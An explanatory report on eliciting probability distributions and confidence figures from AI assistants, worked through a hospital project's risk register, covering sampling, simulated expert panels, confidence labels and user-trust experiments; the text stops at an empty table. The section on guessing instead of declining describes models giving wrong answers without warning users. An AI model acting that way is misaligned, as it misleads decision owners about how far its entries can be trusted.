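Asking the assistant a hundred times what the delay would cost and plotting the answers shows how much the model's answers vary. Using that plot as the distribution is a mistake, because the finance team needs the spread of possible costs.

The two can be very different. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how random each word choice is. A higher temperature spreads the answers out and a lower one bunches them together, but neither changes anything about the hospital project. Most of the answers will also be estimates of a typical cost, so they might all lie between £0.9m and £1.4m even if the model would give a P90 of £3.0m when asked directly.

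Repeating the question doesn't remove the model's errors either. Zou and Liu found that the errors in different answers were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, whether they repeated the request, reworded it or switched to another developer's model. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

If the errors of K answers all have correlation ρ with one another, the error of their average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) times as large as that of one answer. Averaging 20 independent answers would therefore reduce the error to 22% of that of one answer, but with a correlation of 0.95 it falls only to 98%. An analyst who treated these correlated answers as independent would report a margin of error more than four times too small.

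Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give the effect of each factor on its own, when the regression needed its effect with the other factors held fixed. For example, larger houses usually have more bathrooms, so an extra bathroom seems to add more value than it would in a house of a given size. Most of this evidence comes from a small Google model, and Zou and Liu did not compare two leading models with each other. But Hobor and colleagues found a shared error across many models. On questions about the health of Americans, the median of the models' estimates was 18%, while the median of the true values was 40%. A hundred more answers would probably have clustered around the same low figure.

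Repeated answers are still useful for finding badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, four of the GPT-5.1 panel's five first answers were between $171,000 and $180,000, and the other was $560,000. A gap like that is a good reason to reread the question before averaging the answers.

### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can estimate the spread of its answers without generating them. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, sequences of numbers to continue. They recorded the activity in its last eight layers just before it wrote the next number, and had it continue each sequence 100 times. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the percentiles of those 100 answers from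 the recorded activity.

The probe worked well on artificial sequences, where its 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's answers. On real data, such as numbers of births and airline passengers, the same probe's ranges contained 67.7%. A probe trained on real data reached 82% on datasets it hadn't seen.

For these figures, Piskorz and colleagues measured how often the probe's ranges contained the model's own answers, not real outcomes. If the model always predicted twice the true number of passengers, a perfect probe's ranges would contain 90% of the predictions but might never contain the truth. The method is a way of sampling that takes less compute, so it has the same weakness as asking the model a hundred times. It also needs a new probe for each model and access to internal data that most commercial assistants don't provide.

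### A panel of simulated experts

The Delphi method is a long-established way to combine expert judgements. Experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their estimates. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. *Scalable Delphi* gives every role to a language model, including the mediator who writes the summary, and assigns each panellist a persona such as "malware reverse engineer".

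The researchers first tested panels on quantities with known values. They took published success rates of AI agents on three sets of computer-security tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it in a single round. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The correlations largely disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and tasks, so the estimates relied on prior information about those agents and tasks.

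The panellists' ranges were much less convincing than these central estimates, containing the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases. A simulation needs both a good centre and a good spread, so high correlations alone don't justify using a panel's estimates as inputs.

The researchers also repeated three published studies of human experts, and the simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. The study closest to what a simulation requires was a 2019 assessment of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. Human experts gave a P5, P50 and P95 for processes such as melting and the flow of ice into the sea, in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did this for four dates between 2050 and 2300, under low and high warming. Five simulated specialists on each model, including a glacier expert and an ice-sheet modeller, then estimated the same quantities.

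The researchers combined the answers by averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights, which is better than averaging their percentiles. If one expert's 80% range is 1 to 2 metres and another's is 3 to 4, averaging the endpoints gives 2 to 3 metres, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging the distributions gives a range from a little over 1 to a little under 4 metres, which preserves the disagreement.

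All the panels gave distributions with a long upper tail that widened with time and warming, but their medians were less alike. For 2050 with high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, little more than half the human median of 120. The paper describes the models as tracking the human medians at near dates, which overstates the agreement in this case. For 2300 with high warming, the median from Opus 4.1 was 2.6 times that from GPT-5.1. The models may also have read the original study during training, which would make any agreement less impressive.

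A simulated panel is easy to rerun. The GPT-5.1 version of the sea-level study took about 24 minutes and cost $17. When the researchers added measurements made after 2018, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 with high warming, the median dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new measurements departed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet, less than their margins of error. The new evidence clearly changed the panel's estimates, but a cut of 237 millimetres looks too large, and the researchers don't claim that its size was right.

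Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that an estimate is sound. In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before they read the summary and 0.5 points afterwards. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Most of the apparent consensus therefore came from the discussion. The researchers recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty. Both probably understate it, because models from different developers made closely matching errors in Zou and Liu's tests.

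### Having the model write the simulation

An assistant can also build the distribution from its causes. For the hospital project, it might list a late software delivery, failed tests and staff shortages, give each a probability and a cost range, and write code that combines them. People can inspect and correct each part, which they can't do with a single curve.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models do this. In *LLM-BI* (2025), a language model turned a written description of someone's beliefs into all the priors for a small statistical model, and the results were almost identical to those from priors set by hand. However, the test included 100 data points, enough to outweigh most differences between the priors. *AI prompt engineering for risk managers* (Carmona, 2026) describes an assistant for the commercial simulation package @RISK that proposes distributions inside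 a spreadsheet, reviews the user's model, and flags inputs that are probably correlated but entered as independent.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a complete six-step method from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. They developed it for cyberattacks in which criminals use language models.

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
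2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose evidence about what AI can do, usually benchmark results.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty.
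6. Fit curves to the answers and combine them in a simulation.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. The software fits beta curves to probabilities and PERT curves to other quantities. In each run of the simulation, it picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's curves. This avoids pairing a pessimist's high estimates with an optimist's low ones.

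Human experts may need up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried five simulated experts and averaged their estimates. To check consistency, they compared the estimates across two similar benchmarks and found differences of no more than 3.6 percentage points. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns of circularity when language models estimate the risks of language models. This matters less for a hospital's computer project, but the same problem arises when an assistant estimates how often its own work will need correction.

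SaferAI's simulation covers only the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, such as the average damage from an attack, and leaves out the natural variation from one attack to the next. Applied to the hospital project, the same approach might use a chance of lateness between 20% and 40% and an average cost between £1.3m and £1.7m. Multiplying these would give an 80% range of roughly £0.3m to £0.6m. That is a reasonable range for the long-run average cost of such a risk, but it is easy to mistake for a range for this project's actual extra cost, which on the lognormal curve would fall inside it only about one time in twenty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risks with very large rare losses, and they recommend modelling those separately.

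### What the percentiles leave out

Three percentiles can hide two separate peaks. Suppose that half the time, a late project has a short delay costing £0.4m to £0.7m. The other half, the hospital group misses the only suitable weekend for the switch, has to renew the old system's licence, and pays £1.8m to £3.2m. The P10, P50 and P90 could still be close to £0.4m, £1.1m and £3.0m. The lognormal curve through those values puts 45% of late projects between £0.7m and £1.8m, where none would fall. A board that set aside £1.1m would have too much or far too little. The assistant should ask whether the delay could take distinct forms and, if so, record a probability and a range for each.

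A single risk's percentiles also contain no information about other risks. Suppose the group's five projects all use the same supplier, and each has a 30% chance of being late. In one version of the simulation, the projects are independent. In the other, the supplier has a 20% chance of getting into difficulties. If it does, each project has an 80% chance of being late, and if it doesn't, the chance is 17.5%. The five register rows are identical in both versions, because (20% × 80%) + (80% × 17.5%) = 30%.

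| | Independent projects | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given project is late | 30% | 30% |
| Average number of late projects | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that none is late | 17% | 31% |
| Chance that all five are late | 0.2% | 6.6% |

A board that read only the rows, or a simulation that treated them as independent, would put the chance of five late projects at about 1 in 400, when it is 1 in 15. The error from adding P90s has the same cause, but this one is harder to notice in a simulation, because the software produces a smooth, professional-looking total whether or not the rows are treated as independent.

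SaferAI's method handles a shared cause by adding it to the simulation, as in the supplier example. When nobody can name the cause, analysts can use a copula, a formula that makes high values of several quantities tend to occur together without changing the individual curves. Murray and colleagues avoided copulas to keep their method simple, and they don't model some likely links, such as easier attacks attracting more attackers.

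Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. But they also see a practical reason to make it. The number of pairs of inputs grows much faster than the number of inputs, so estimating every correlation soon takes more guesses than estimating the risks themselves, and those guesses can add more uncertainty than they remove.

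A sensible compromise for a company register is to model only the two or three causes that many rows share, such as a supplier, a budget or a key team. The assistant can find candidates by searching the register for recurring names. It can then run the simulation with and without the shared causes and report both totals. If the totals are close, the finance team can ignore the shared causes, but if they are far apart, those causes should probably have their own rows.

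## The different meanings of confidence

Suppose a paper to the hospital group's board uses the finance team's simulation to give the reserve for a late project "at 80% confidence". One reader may take this to mean the upper end of the 80% range, £3.0m, which the cost has a 10% chance of exceeding. A project manager more likely means the P80, £2.1m, which the cost has a 20% chance of exceeding. An auditor may read the phrase as a comment on the evidence. If an AI assistant wrote the paper, 80% could even be its estimate of the chance that it did the calculation correctly.

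These four uses of "confidence" describe different things, and an organisation would need different records to check them.

| Use | Example from the hospital project | What past cases could show |
|---|---|---|
| Level of a range | "80% confidence that the extra cost will be £0.4m to £3.0m" | Whether 80% of costs fell inside such ranges |
| Percentile | "A reserve of £2.1m gives 80% confidence" | Whether 80% of costs stayed within such reserves |
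| Analytic confidence | "30% chance of lateness, low confidence" | Nothing obvious, because "low" predicts no outcome |
| Answer confidence | "The contract has no penalty clause, 80% confident" | Whether 80% of such answers were right |

The range and the percentile describe the cost. Analytic confidence is a rating, usually low, moderate or high, of the evidence behind an estimate. Answer confidence is an assistant's stated chance that its own answer is correct. Nobody can work out either kind of confidence from the cost figures.

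### A coin, a new supplier and a weak report

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A yes-or-no event can't be more uncertain than that, but analytic confidence in the 50% is high because the evidence for it is excellent.

Suppose the hospital group hires a supplier with no record, and the assistant puts the chance of a late first delivery at 50% because it has no evidence either way. The probability is the same as for the coin, but analytic confidence is low, so new evidence changes the estimate more. The chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% after three heads in a row. But if the supplier's first three deliveries are late, the chance that the fourth will be late rises to 80%, assuming that every rate of lateness from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start.

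The difference also matters if the group depends on the supplier more than once. Five coin tosses all come up heads about 3% of the time, but on the same assumption as before, the supplier's first five deliveries have about a 17% chance of all being late. Readers couldn't tell this from five register rows that each gave only a 50% probability.

For a single delivery, with no chance to learn more first, the supplier's 50% and the coin's 50% justify the same decision. Many people feel otherwise. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black marbles and one with an unknown mix of red and black. People often pay extra to draw from the known urn when red wins, which implies they put the chance of red in the other urn below 50%. They also pay extra when black wins, which implies the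 same about black, even though the two chances must add up to 100%.

Answer confidence can differ from the other kinds of confidence when an assistant summarises somebody else's work. Suppose a consultant's report, based on two short interviews, predicts that moving the records will take six weeks. The assistant reports this prediction correctly and could fairly be 98% confident in its summary. But the evidence for the prediction is weak, and the move might have only a 40% chance of finishing in that time. If the assistant's software prints "98% confidence" next to "six weeks", readers could be badly misled about the move, even though the figure is accurate for the summary.

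### When "high confidence" stands in for "likely"

Intelligence analysts have tried for years to keep probability and analytic confidence separate, with limited success. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examines the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, a joint assessment by the American agencies. By the estimate's own definitions, high confidence meant high-quality information, moderate confidence meant credible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant fragmentary information.

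The key judgements, however, used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgement. For example, one expressed "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. A reader couldn't tell whether the chance that it had restarted was closer to 20% or 60%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser say people confuse likelihood with confidence because they think the analyst's job is to find the one right answer to each question. An analyst who thinks this way will feel surer of the answer as the evidence improves, so likelihood and confidence seem to be the same thing. If the aim is instead to describe the uncertainty, the analyst can be highly confident that the odds are even.

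Official rules have not cleared up the confusion. The US National Intelligence University (2024) describes their history in a research paper completed in 2019. After the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty or confidence. The first version of the ICD 203 directive, in 2007, required a confidence level but didn't define it, and agencies chose different criteria. In 2013 a senior official told analysts to state probability and confidence separately, and the 2015 version included this rule. Agencies were still revising their guidance in 2018. Most reports also appeared to default to "moderate", so the label gave readers little information.

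Readers also confuse probability with confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found this among both intelligence analysts and other participants. They ran two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 analysts, and the second with 624. A confidence level should change the width of the range a reader imagines around an estimate without moving the middle, but in the experiments it moved the middle more than it changed the width.

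A reader of "30% chance of lateness, low confidence" might therefore think the chance is 20%, when the assistant meant "30%, but it could reasonably be anything from 15% to 50%". The sample of analysts was small, and their work is fairly different from project management. But analysts have official definitions of the three confidence levels and most boards don't, so boards probably wouldn't interpret them much better.

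### Confidence triplets

One response is to replace the labels with numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes "confidence triplets" for catastrophic risks from AI, for which there is little data. The method would work in any risk register.

In Lohn's example, a die has one visible side with a star, two visible sides that are blank, and three hidden sides. The triplet is therefore [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], where the numbers represent certainty that a roll will land on a star, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

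Suppose we can see three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. Lohn uses the term belief for the share of all sides known to have stars, which is 1/6. Plausibility is the share that could have stars given the evidence, which is 4/6 because the three hidden sides also count. Probability is the share of stars among the visible sides, or 1/3. Someone who asks how likely, how certain or how plausible a star is should therefore get three different answers.

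Many triplets fit the same probability. The hospital's 30% could stand for [0.27, 0.63, 0.10], from an assistant that has read nearly everything relevant, or for [0.03, 0.07, 0.90], from one that has seen very little. The coin is [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the new supplier is [0, 0, 1], so triplets do separate the two cases. (For the supplier, the formula for the probability is zero divided by zero, so the 50% has to come from an extra assumption.)

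Triplets can also show where people disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of human extinction from it by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have the same belief of 0.0005, if the worried group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree about the evidence against it. The arguments the real groups gave in a related study suggest that their beliefs differed too.

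What people mean by a percentage matters even more when someone combines several. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a system will fail. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in failure is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.80). If they represent certainty that the system won't fail, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, so they don't suit agents that run on the same model and read the same files.

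Triplets are hard to check. In the die example, you can measure ignorance by counting the hidden sides, but a project has no fixed number of facts, so an assistant that reports 0.5 ignorance about a project has nothing to count. An organisation can compare a series of 30% estimates with how often the events happened, but no outcome would show that the 0.5 should have been 0.7. Lohn accepts that triplets might be less accurate than probabilities, and defends them mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk.

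The two questions behind the triplet are useful even without the decimals. Lohn recommends asking experts for the probability as usual, then asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An assistant could answer each question about the evidence in one sentence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue for reporting a single probability. In early 2011, American officials were trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Suppose the chance was 80% if a suspected courier still worked for al-Qaeda, and 40% if analysts had misread the evidence about the courier. If the first possibility is twice as credible as the second, the overall chance is two thirds of 80% plus one third of 40%, or 67%. Reporting "40% to 80%" instead omits the relative credibility of the two possibilities and leaves the decision owner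 to guess it.

President Obama heard estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% from different advisers, which average 69%, and reportedly concluded that the odds were fifty-fifty. One view is that analysts should express ambiguity by stating how far the estimate could move, not by changing the probability itself.

### How far the estimate would move

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, split analytic confidence into three parts.

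- Reliability of available evidence is the extent to which a judgement depends on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how far sensible people could disagree about the probability.
- Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate might change with the further study that time and money allow.

People can distinguish between how reliable their evidence is, how much room there is for disagreement, and how likely they are to change their minds. In one experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each of these on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. For Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the 2016 election, a single rating of "high" or "moderate" confidence would have hidden that people tended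 to report plenty of reliable evidence and little prospect of changing their minds, but also unusually wide room for disagreement.

In the other experiment, 223 officers and officials at the US National War College read about decisions such as a hostage rescue. The researchers varied the probability and each part of confidence separately, and each affected some of the readers' judgements. Responsiveness affected whether readers wanted to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other answer. The cases were short and invented, so the experiment shows that professionals notice the distinctions, but it is weaker evidence of how they use them in real decisions.

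Responsiveness is also the easiest part to test, because the assistant is forecasting a number that the organisation will later have. Suppose the hospital's supplier will run a trial migration in March. The assistant could write: "There is a 30% chance of missing the go-live date. The trial has a 70% chance of succeeding. Success would lower the risk of missing the date to about 15%, and failure would raise it to about 65%."

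The average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal today's estimate. Here, 70% of 15% plus 30% of 65% is 30%. If the average came to 40%, the assistant would already have reason to raise its estimate. The drop in the expected Brier score, from 0.21 before the trial to about 0.16 after it, measures how useful the trial is as evidence. Inspecting a fair coin wouldn't improve the expected score.

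The same rule helps with a dispute about whether anyone can be almost certain and have low confidence. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow. But Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a similar real case, in which Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but the agency couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he offered the judgement with low confidence.

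If an estimate is 99%, and the average of its later values must also be 99%, the chance that it will ever fall to 50% is at most 2%. Someone who is almost certain therefore can't also expect new evidence to change the estimate much, and in that sense the combination is nonsensical. But Hayden was describing the reliability of the evidence. A judgement can be nearly certain even when it rests mostly on general knowledge, as when a doctor tells an untested patient that they are unlikely to have a very rare disease.

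An organisation that already uses low, moderate and high can test the labels more simply by comparing each quarter's estimates with the previous quarter's and averaging the size of the changes for each label. If the "low" estimates moved by 15 percentage points and the "high" ones by four, the labels are informative. If both moved by nine, the column is probably not useful. With an assistant, a risk manager can run the test without waiting a quarter. They can hold back one document, ask for an estimate and how far it might move, and then supply the document to see how far it does.

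How much an estimate moves with new evidence doesn't show how accurate it is. An assistant that ignored new evidence would appear very confident, and one that overreacted would appear unsure. The simulated sea-level panel probably overreacted when it cut its median by a fifth after tiny changes in the measurements. Some estimates also stay the same because nobody can learn more in time. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 as an example. Any figure is largely speculation, but further study would hardly change it, so confidence is low if it means the strength of the evidence and high if it means the stability of the estimate. It's better to write "no record for this supplier; the March trial could double this estimate" than to choose a single label.

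### What people think an AI's percentage means

Many people now see the word "confidence" below a chatbot's answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines how Americans interpret these confidence figures, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 AI users and an experiment with 5,151 people. The data date from March to June 2025.

In one interview study, the participants, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed on what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

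Readers act differently depending on how they interpret a confidence figure. If an assistant marks a ten-line summary of a contract "85%", a reader who thinks the system has checked it will probably check nothing. A reader who thinks 85% of the summary is accurate will look for one or two bad lines. But the summary may be entirely right, or entirely wrong because it is based on a superseded contract.

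In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways people checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and appeared with a confidence indicator, source labels, both or neither. The indicator showed either high or low confidence, written as 85% or 30% in the version that used numbers. The researchers assigned the indicators at random, so high confidence was as likely to appear beside a wrong answer as beside a right one.

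The confidence indicators made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave answers marked as high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62, which is still well above the middle of the scale. Percentages produced the least initial trust of any indicator, though most people in the interviews had preferred them to labels.

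The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or the overall impression of the chatbot, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about 0.5 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong.

Trust also fell further after a confident mistake than after a hesitant one, perhaps partly because high confidence had first raised people's trust a little. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. That doesn't quite follow for a risk register, where understating confidence is as badly calibrated as overstating it.

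Unsurprisingly, a forecast of whether an answer is correct stops mattering once people know the correct answer. Decision owners usually have to act before they know, and may not find out for a year. Each participant also saw only one answer, so nobody could learn whether the chatbot's 85% was reliable. The experiment is good evidence that people don't know what to do with an unexplained figure, but it can't show how much a reliable figure would help someone who had used it for months.

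### Guessing instead of declining

An answer-confidence figure is worth reporting only if the model can distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses. One rough test is whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information it needs.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. To calculate it, the firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and finds the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because the rate leaves out every question the model got right, it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 60, for a rate of 25%. The second model guesses less, but half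 of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 29% for the first.

The rate does help the decision owner interpret blank and completed fields in the register. If a model nearly always declines to answer when it doesn't know, a blank field is informative and a completed one deserves some trust. If it guesses in more than half of those cases, the decision owner will often get no warning that an entry is a guess. The rate doesn't measure whether stated percentages are accurate, though, so a model that often guesses might still attach sensible odds to its guesses.

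The questions are about general knowledge, while an assistant drafting a risk register mostly needs facts from the organisation's own files. For those facts, it can replace a percentage with something the reader can check. "No penalty clause in the main contract; schedule B was not in the folder" is more useful than "No penalty clause (80% confident)", because the project manager then knows which document to open.

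### What the labs ask of their models

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI ranks the possible replies to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI wants its models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more readily when a mistake could be serious. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence and reasoning.

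Whether a model should guess depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a ranking alone doesn't settle it. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point and declining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses four points, the chance must be above 80%. A wrongly reported penalty clause could cost a hospital group far more than a blank field, so its instructions could set the 80% threshold: "Answer only if you are at least 80% sure. Otherwise write 'not found' and list the documents you searched." This works only as well as the model can estimate its chance of being right, which the group can check on a few dozen questions whose answers it already knows.

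The guidelines mainly concern how honestly a model conveys its own certainty. They don't define low, moderate and high for the evidence behind a register entry, so the organisation has to define them or, better, ask for the evidence instead of a label. For the consultant's forecast, the assistant could write: "The report predicts six weeks, based on two interviews. I put the chance of finishing in six weeks at 40%, and the trial migration in March is the next good test."

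## What the format changes in the decision

Suppose the hospital group can hire a second testing team for £200,000, and the project manager expects the team to cut the chance of missing the go-live date from 30% to 10%. A late project costs an extra £1.5m on average, so a cut of 20 percentage points saves 20% of £1.5m, or £300,000, on average. The team is worth hiring because the expected saving is £100,000 more than the team costs.

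A board that saw only "medium risk" before the measure and "low risk" after it would have no figure to compare with the £200,000. Official probability words hardly help. On the American intelligence scale, ICD 203, the team would move the project from "unlikely" (20–45%) to "very unlikely" (5–20%), which could mean a cut of anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points and a saving of anywhere from £15,000 to £600,000.

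The format matters here because the team's price is close to the saving. If the team cost only £10,000, lowering the chance by less than one percentage point would cover the cost, and the board could safely approve the team knowing only that the risk was "medium". The board should refuse a £1m team, since even removing the risk entirely would save only £450,000.

An assistant can also report the break-even point. £200,000 is about 13% of £1.5m, so the team has to cut the chance of lateness by at least 13 points, from 30% to 17%. This is useful because the 10%, a conditional forecast, is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. The board may find it easier to judge whether the team would cut the chance to below 17% than to defend an exact 10%.

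### A limit on large losses

Averages work well for an organisation with many risks of this size, because good and bad luck roughly even out. They are a poor guide to a loss the organisation couldn't easily absorb, so boards also set limits. Suppose the hospital group rejects any project with more than a 5% chance of losing over £3m. The register entry implies a 3% chance, so the project passes.

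The 3% is right only if the assistant's ranges are well calibrated. Suppose the group checks its records and finds that the assistant's 80% ranges contained only 60% of the actual costs, with the misses split evenly above and below the range. A late project then has a 20% chance of costing more than the top of the range. The overall chance becomes 6%, so the project no longer passes, even though neither the project nor its register entry has changed.

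| Costs inside the assistant's 80% ranges | Late projects costing over £3.0m | Overall chance of losing over £3.0m | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 3% | Pass |
| 70% | 15% | 4.5% | Pass |
| 60% | 20% | 6% | Fail |
| 50% | 25% | 7.5% | Fail |

The hospital project would exceed its limit if coverage fell below two thirds. Most of the models in Vivalt's tests would keep it within the limit, but GPT-5.1, with 65% coverage, would put it just over, at 5.2%.

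Assuming that the misses split evenly above and below the range is also fairly generous for costs, because optimistic planners mostly err by underestimating them. If all the misses in the 60% case were above the range, the chance of losing over £3m would be 12%.

Ranges that are too narrow reverse the decision about the limit, but they strengthen the case for hiring the testing team. If £0.4m to £3.0m is really a 60% range, very high costs are more likely than the assistant estimated. A lognormal curve through the relabelled values has an average of about £2.2m instead of £1.5m, so the team would save about £450,000. An error in the chance of lateness can weaken the case for the team, even though the project passes the limit comfortably. If projects that the assistant gives a 30% chance of being late are late only 20% of the time, and the team still gets the chance down to 10%, it saves £150,000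 and isn't worth its price.

### Hiring now or waiting for the trial

The board could also wait for the supplier's trial migration in March, which would lower the chance of lateness to 15% if it succeeded and raise it to 65% if it failed. Suppose hiring the testing team at any point would cut the chance of lateness by two thirds.

After a successful trial, the team would cut the chance from 15% to 5%. That would save £150,000, which is less than the team's £200,000 cost, so the group wouldn't hire it. After a failed trial, the team would cut the chance from 65% to about 22%, saving £650,000, or £450,000 more than it costs. The trial has a 30% chance of failing, so waiting for the result is worth £135,000 on average (30% of £450,000), compared with £100,000 for hiring the team now.

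Neither "30%" nor "30%, low confidence" would show the board that waiting is better.

Waiting has only a small advantage, though. If a team hired in March had time to remove only half the chance of lateness, waiting would be worth about £86,000, and the group should hire now. The advantage also disappears if the assistant's ranges are too narrow and the average late cost is really £2.2m. The team would then just cover its cost even after a successful trial, so the group would hire it whatever the trial's result and would have no reason to wait.

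### What people do with an AI's doubts

These calculations assume that the decision owner acts on the figures. Experiments on how people use uncertainty from AI systems give mixed support for that assumption.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 members of the American public a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. On the exam questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

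In a second experiment, each explanation expressed one of three levels of confidence: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants responded sensibly to these phrases. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them spot wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. Participants judged the model's accuracy better in these cases, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one. A decision owner is often in a stronger position,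 because they can check the contract if they doubt the assistant's reading of it, or hold a larger reserve if they doubt a cost estimate.

The wording of a doubt may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that, in a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The finding may still apply even though the models of 2024 are long out of date, because readers probably change more slowly than models.

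Villavicencio and colleagues tested how finely an AI should break down its uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a score for the whole answer, the third a score for each step in the reasoning, and the fourth shading on the words the model was least sure of.

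None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group with no display got 66% right, and the others got 62% to 65%. But the displays did change how people behaved. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no display (73% against 67%). Those who saw scores for the reasoning steps followed fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because studying the steps felt like checking the answer. An assistant that attaches a percentage to every assumption in a register entry could discourage checking in the same way. The researchers deliberately didn't correct the model's scores for overconfidence, so better scores might have helped more.

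*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found that reporting uncertainty improved decisions. In the experiment, 272 Americans judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, given facts such as age, education and working hours. Most participants had help from a prediction program, which wasn't a language model and was right in 80% of the cases.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
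|---|---|
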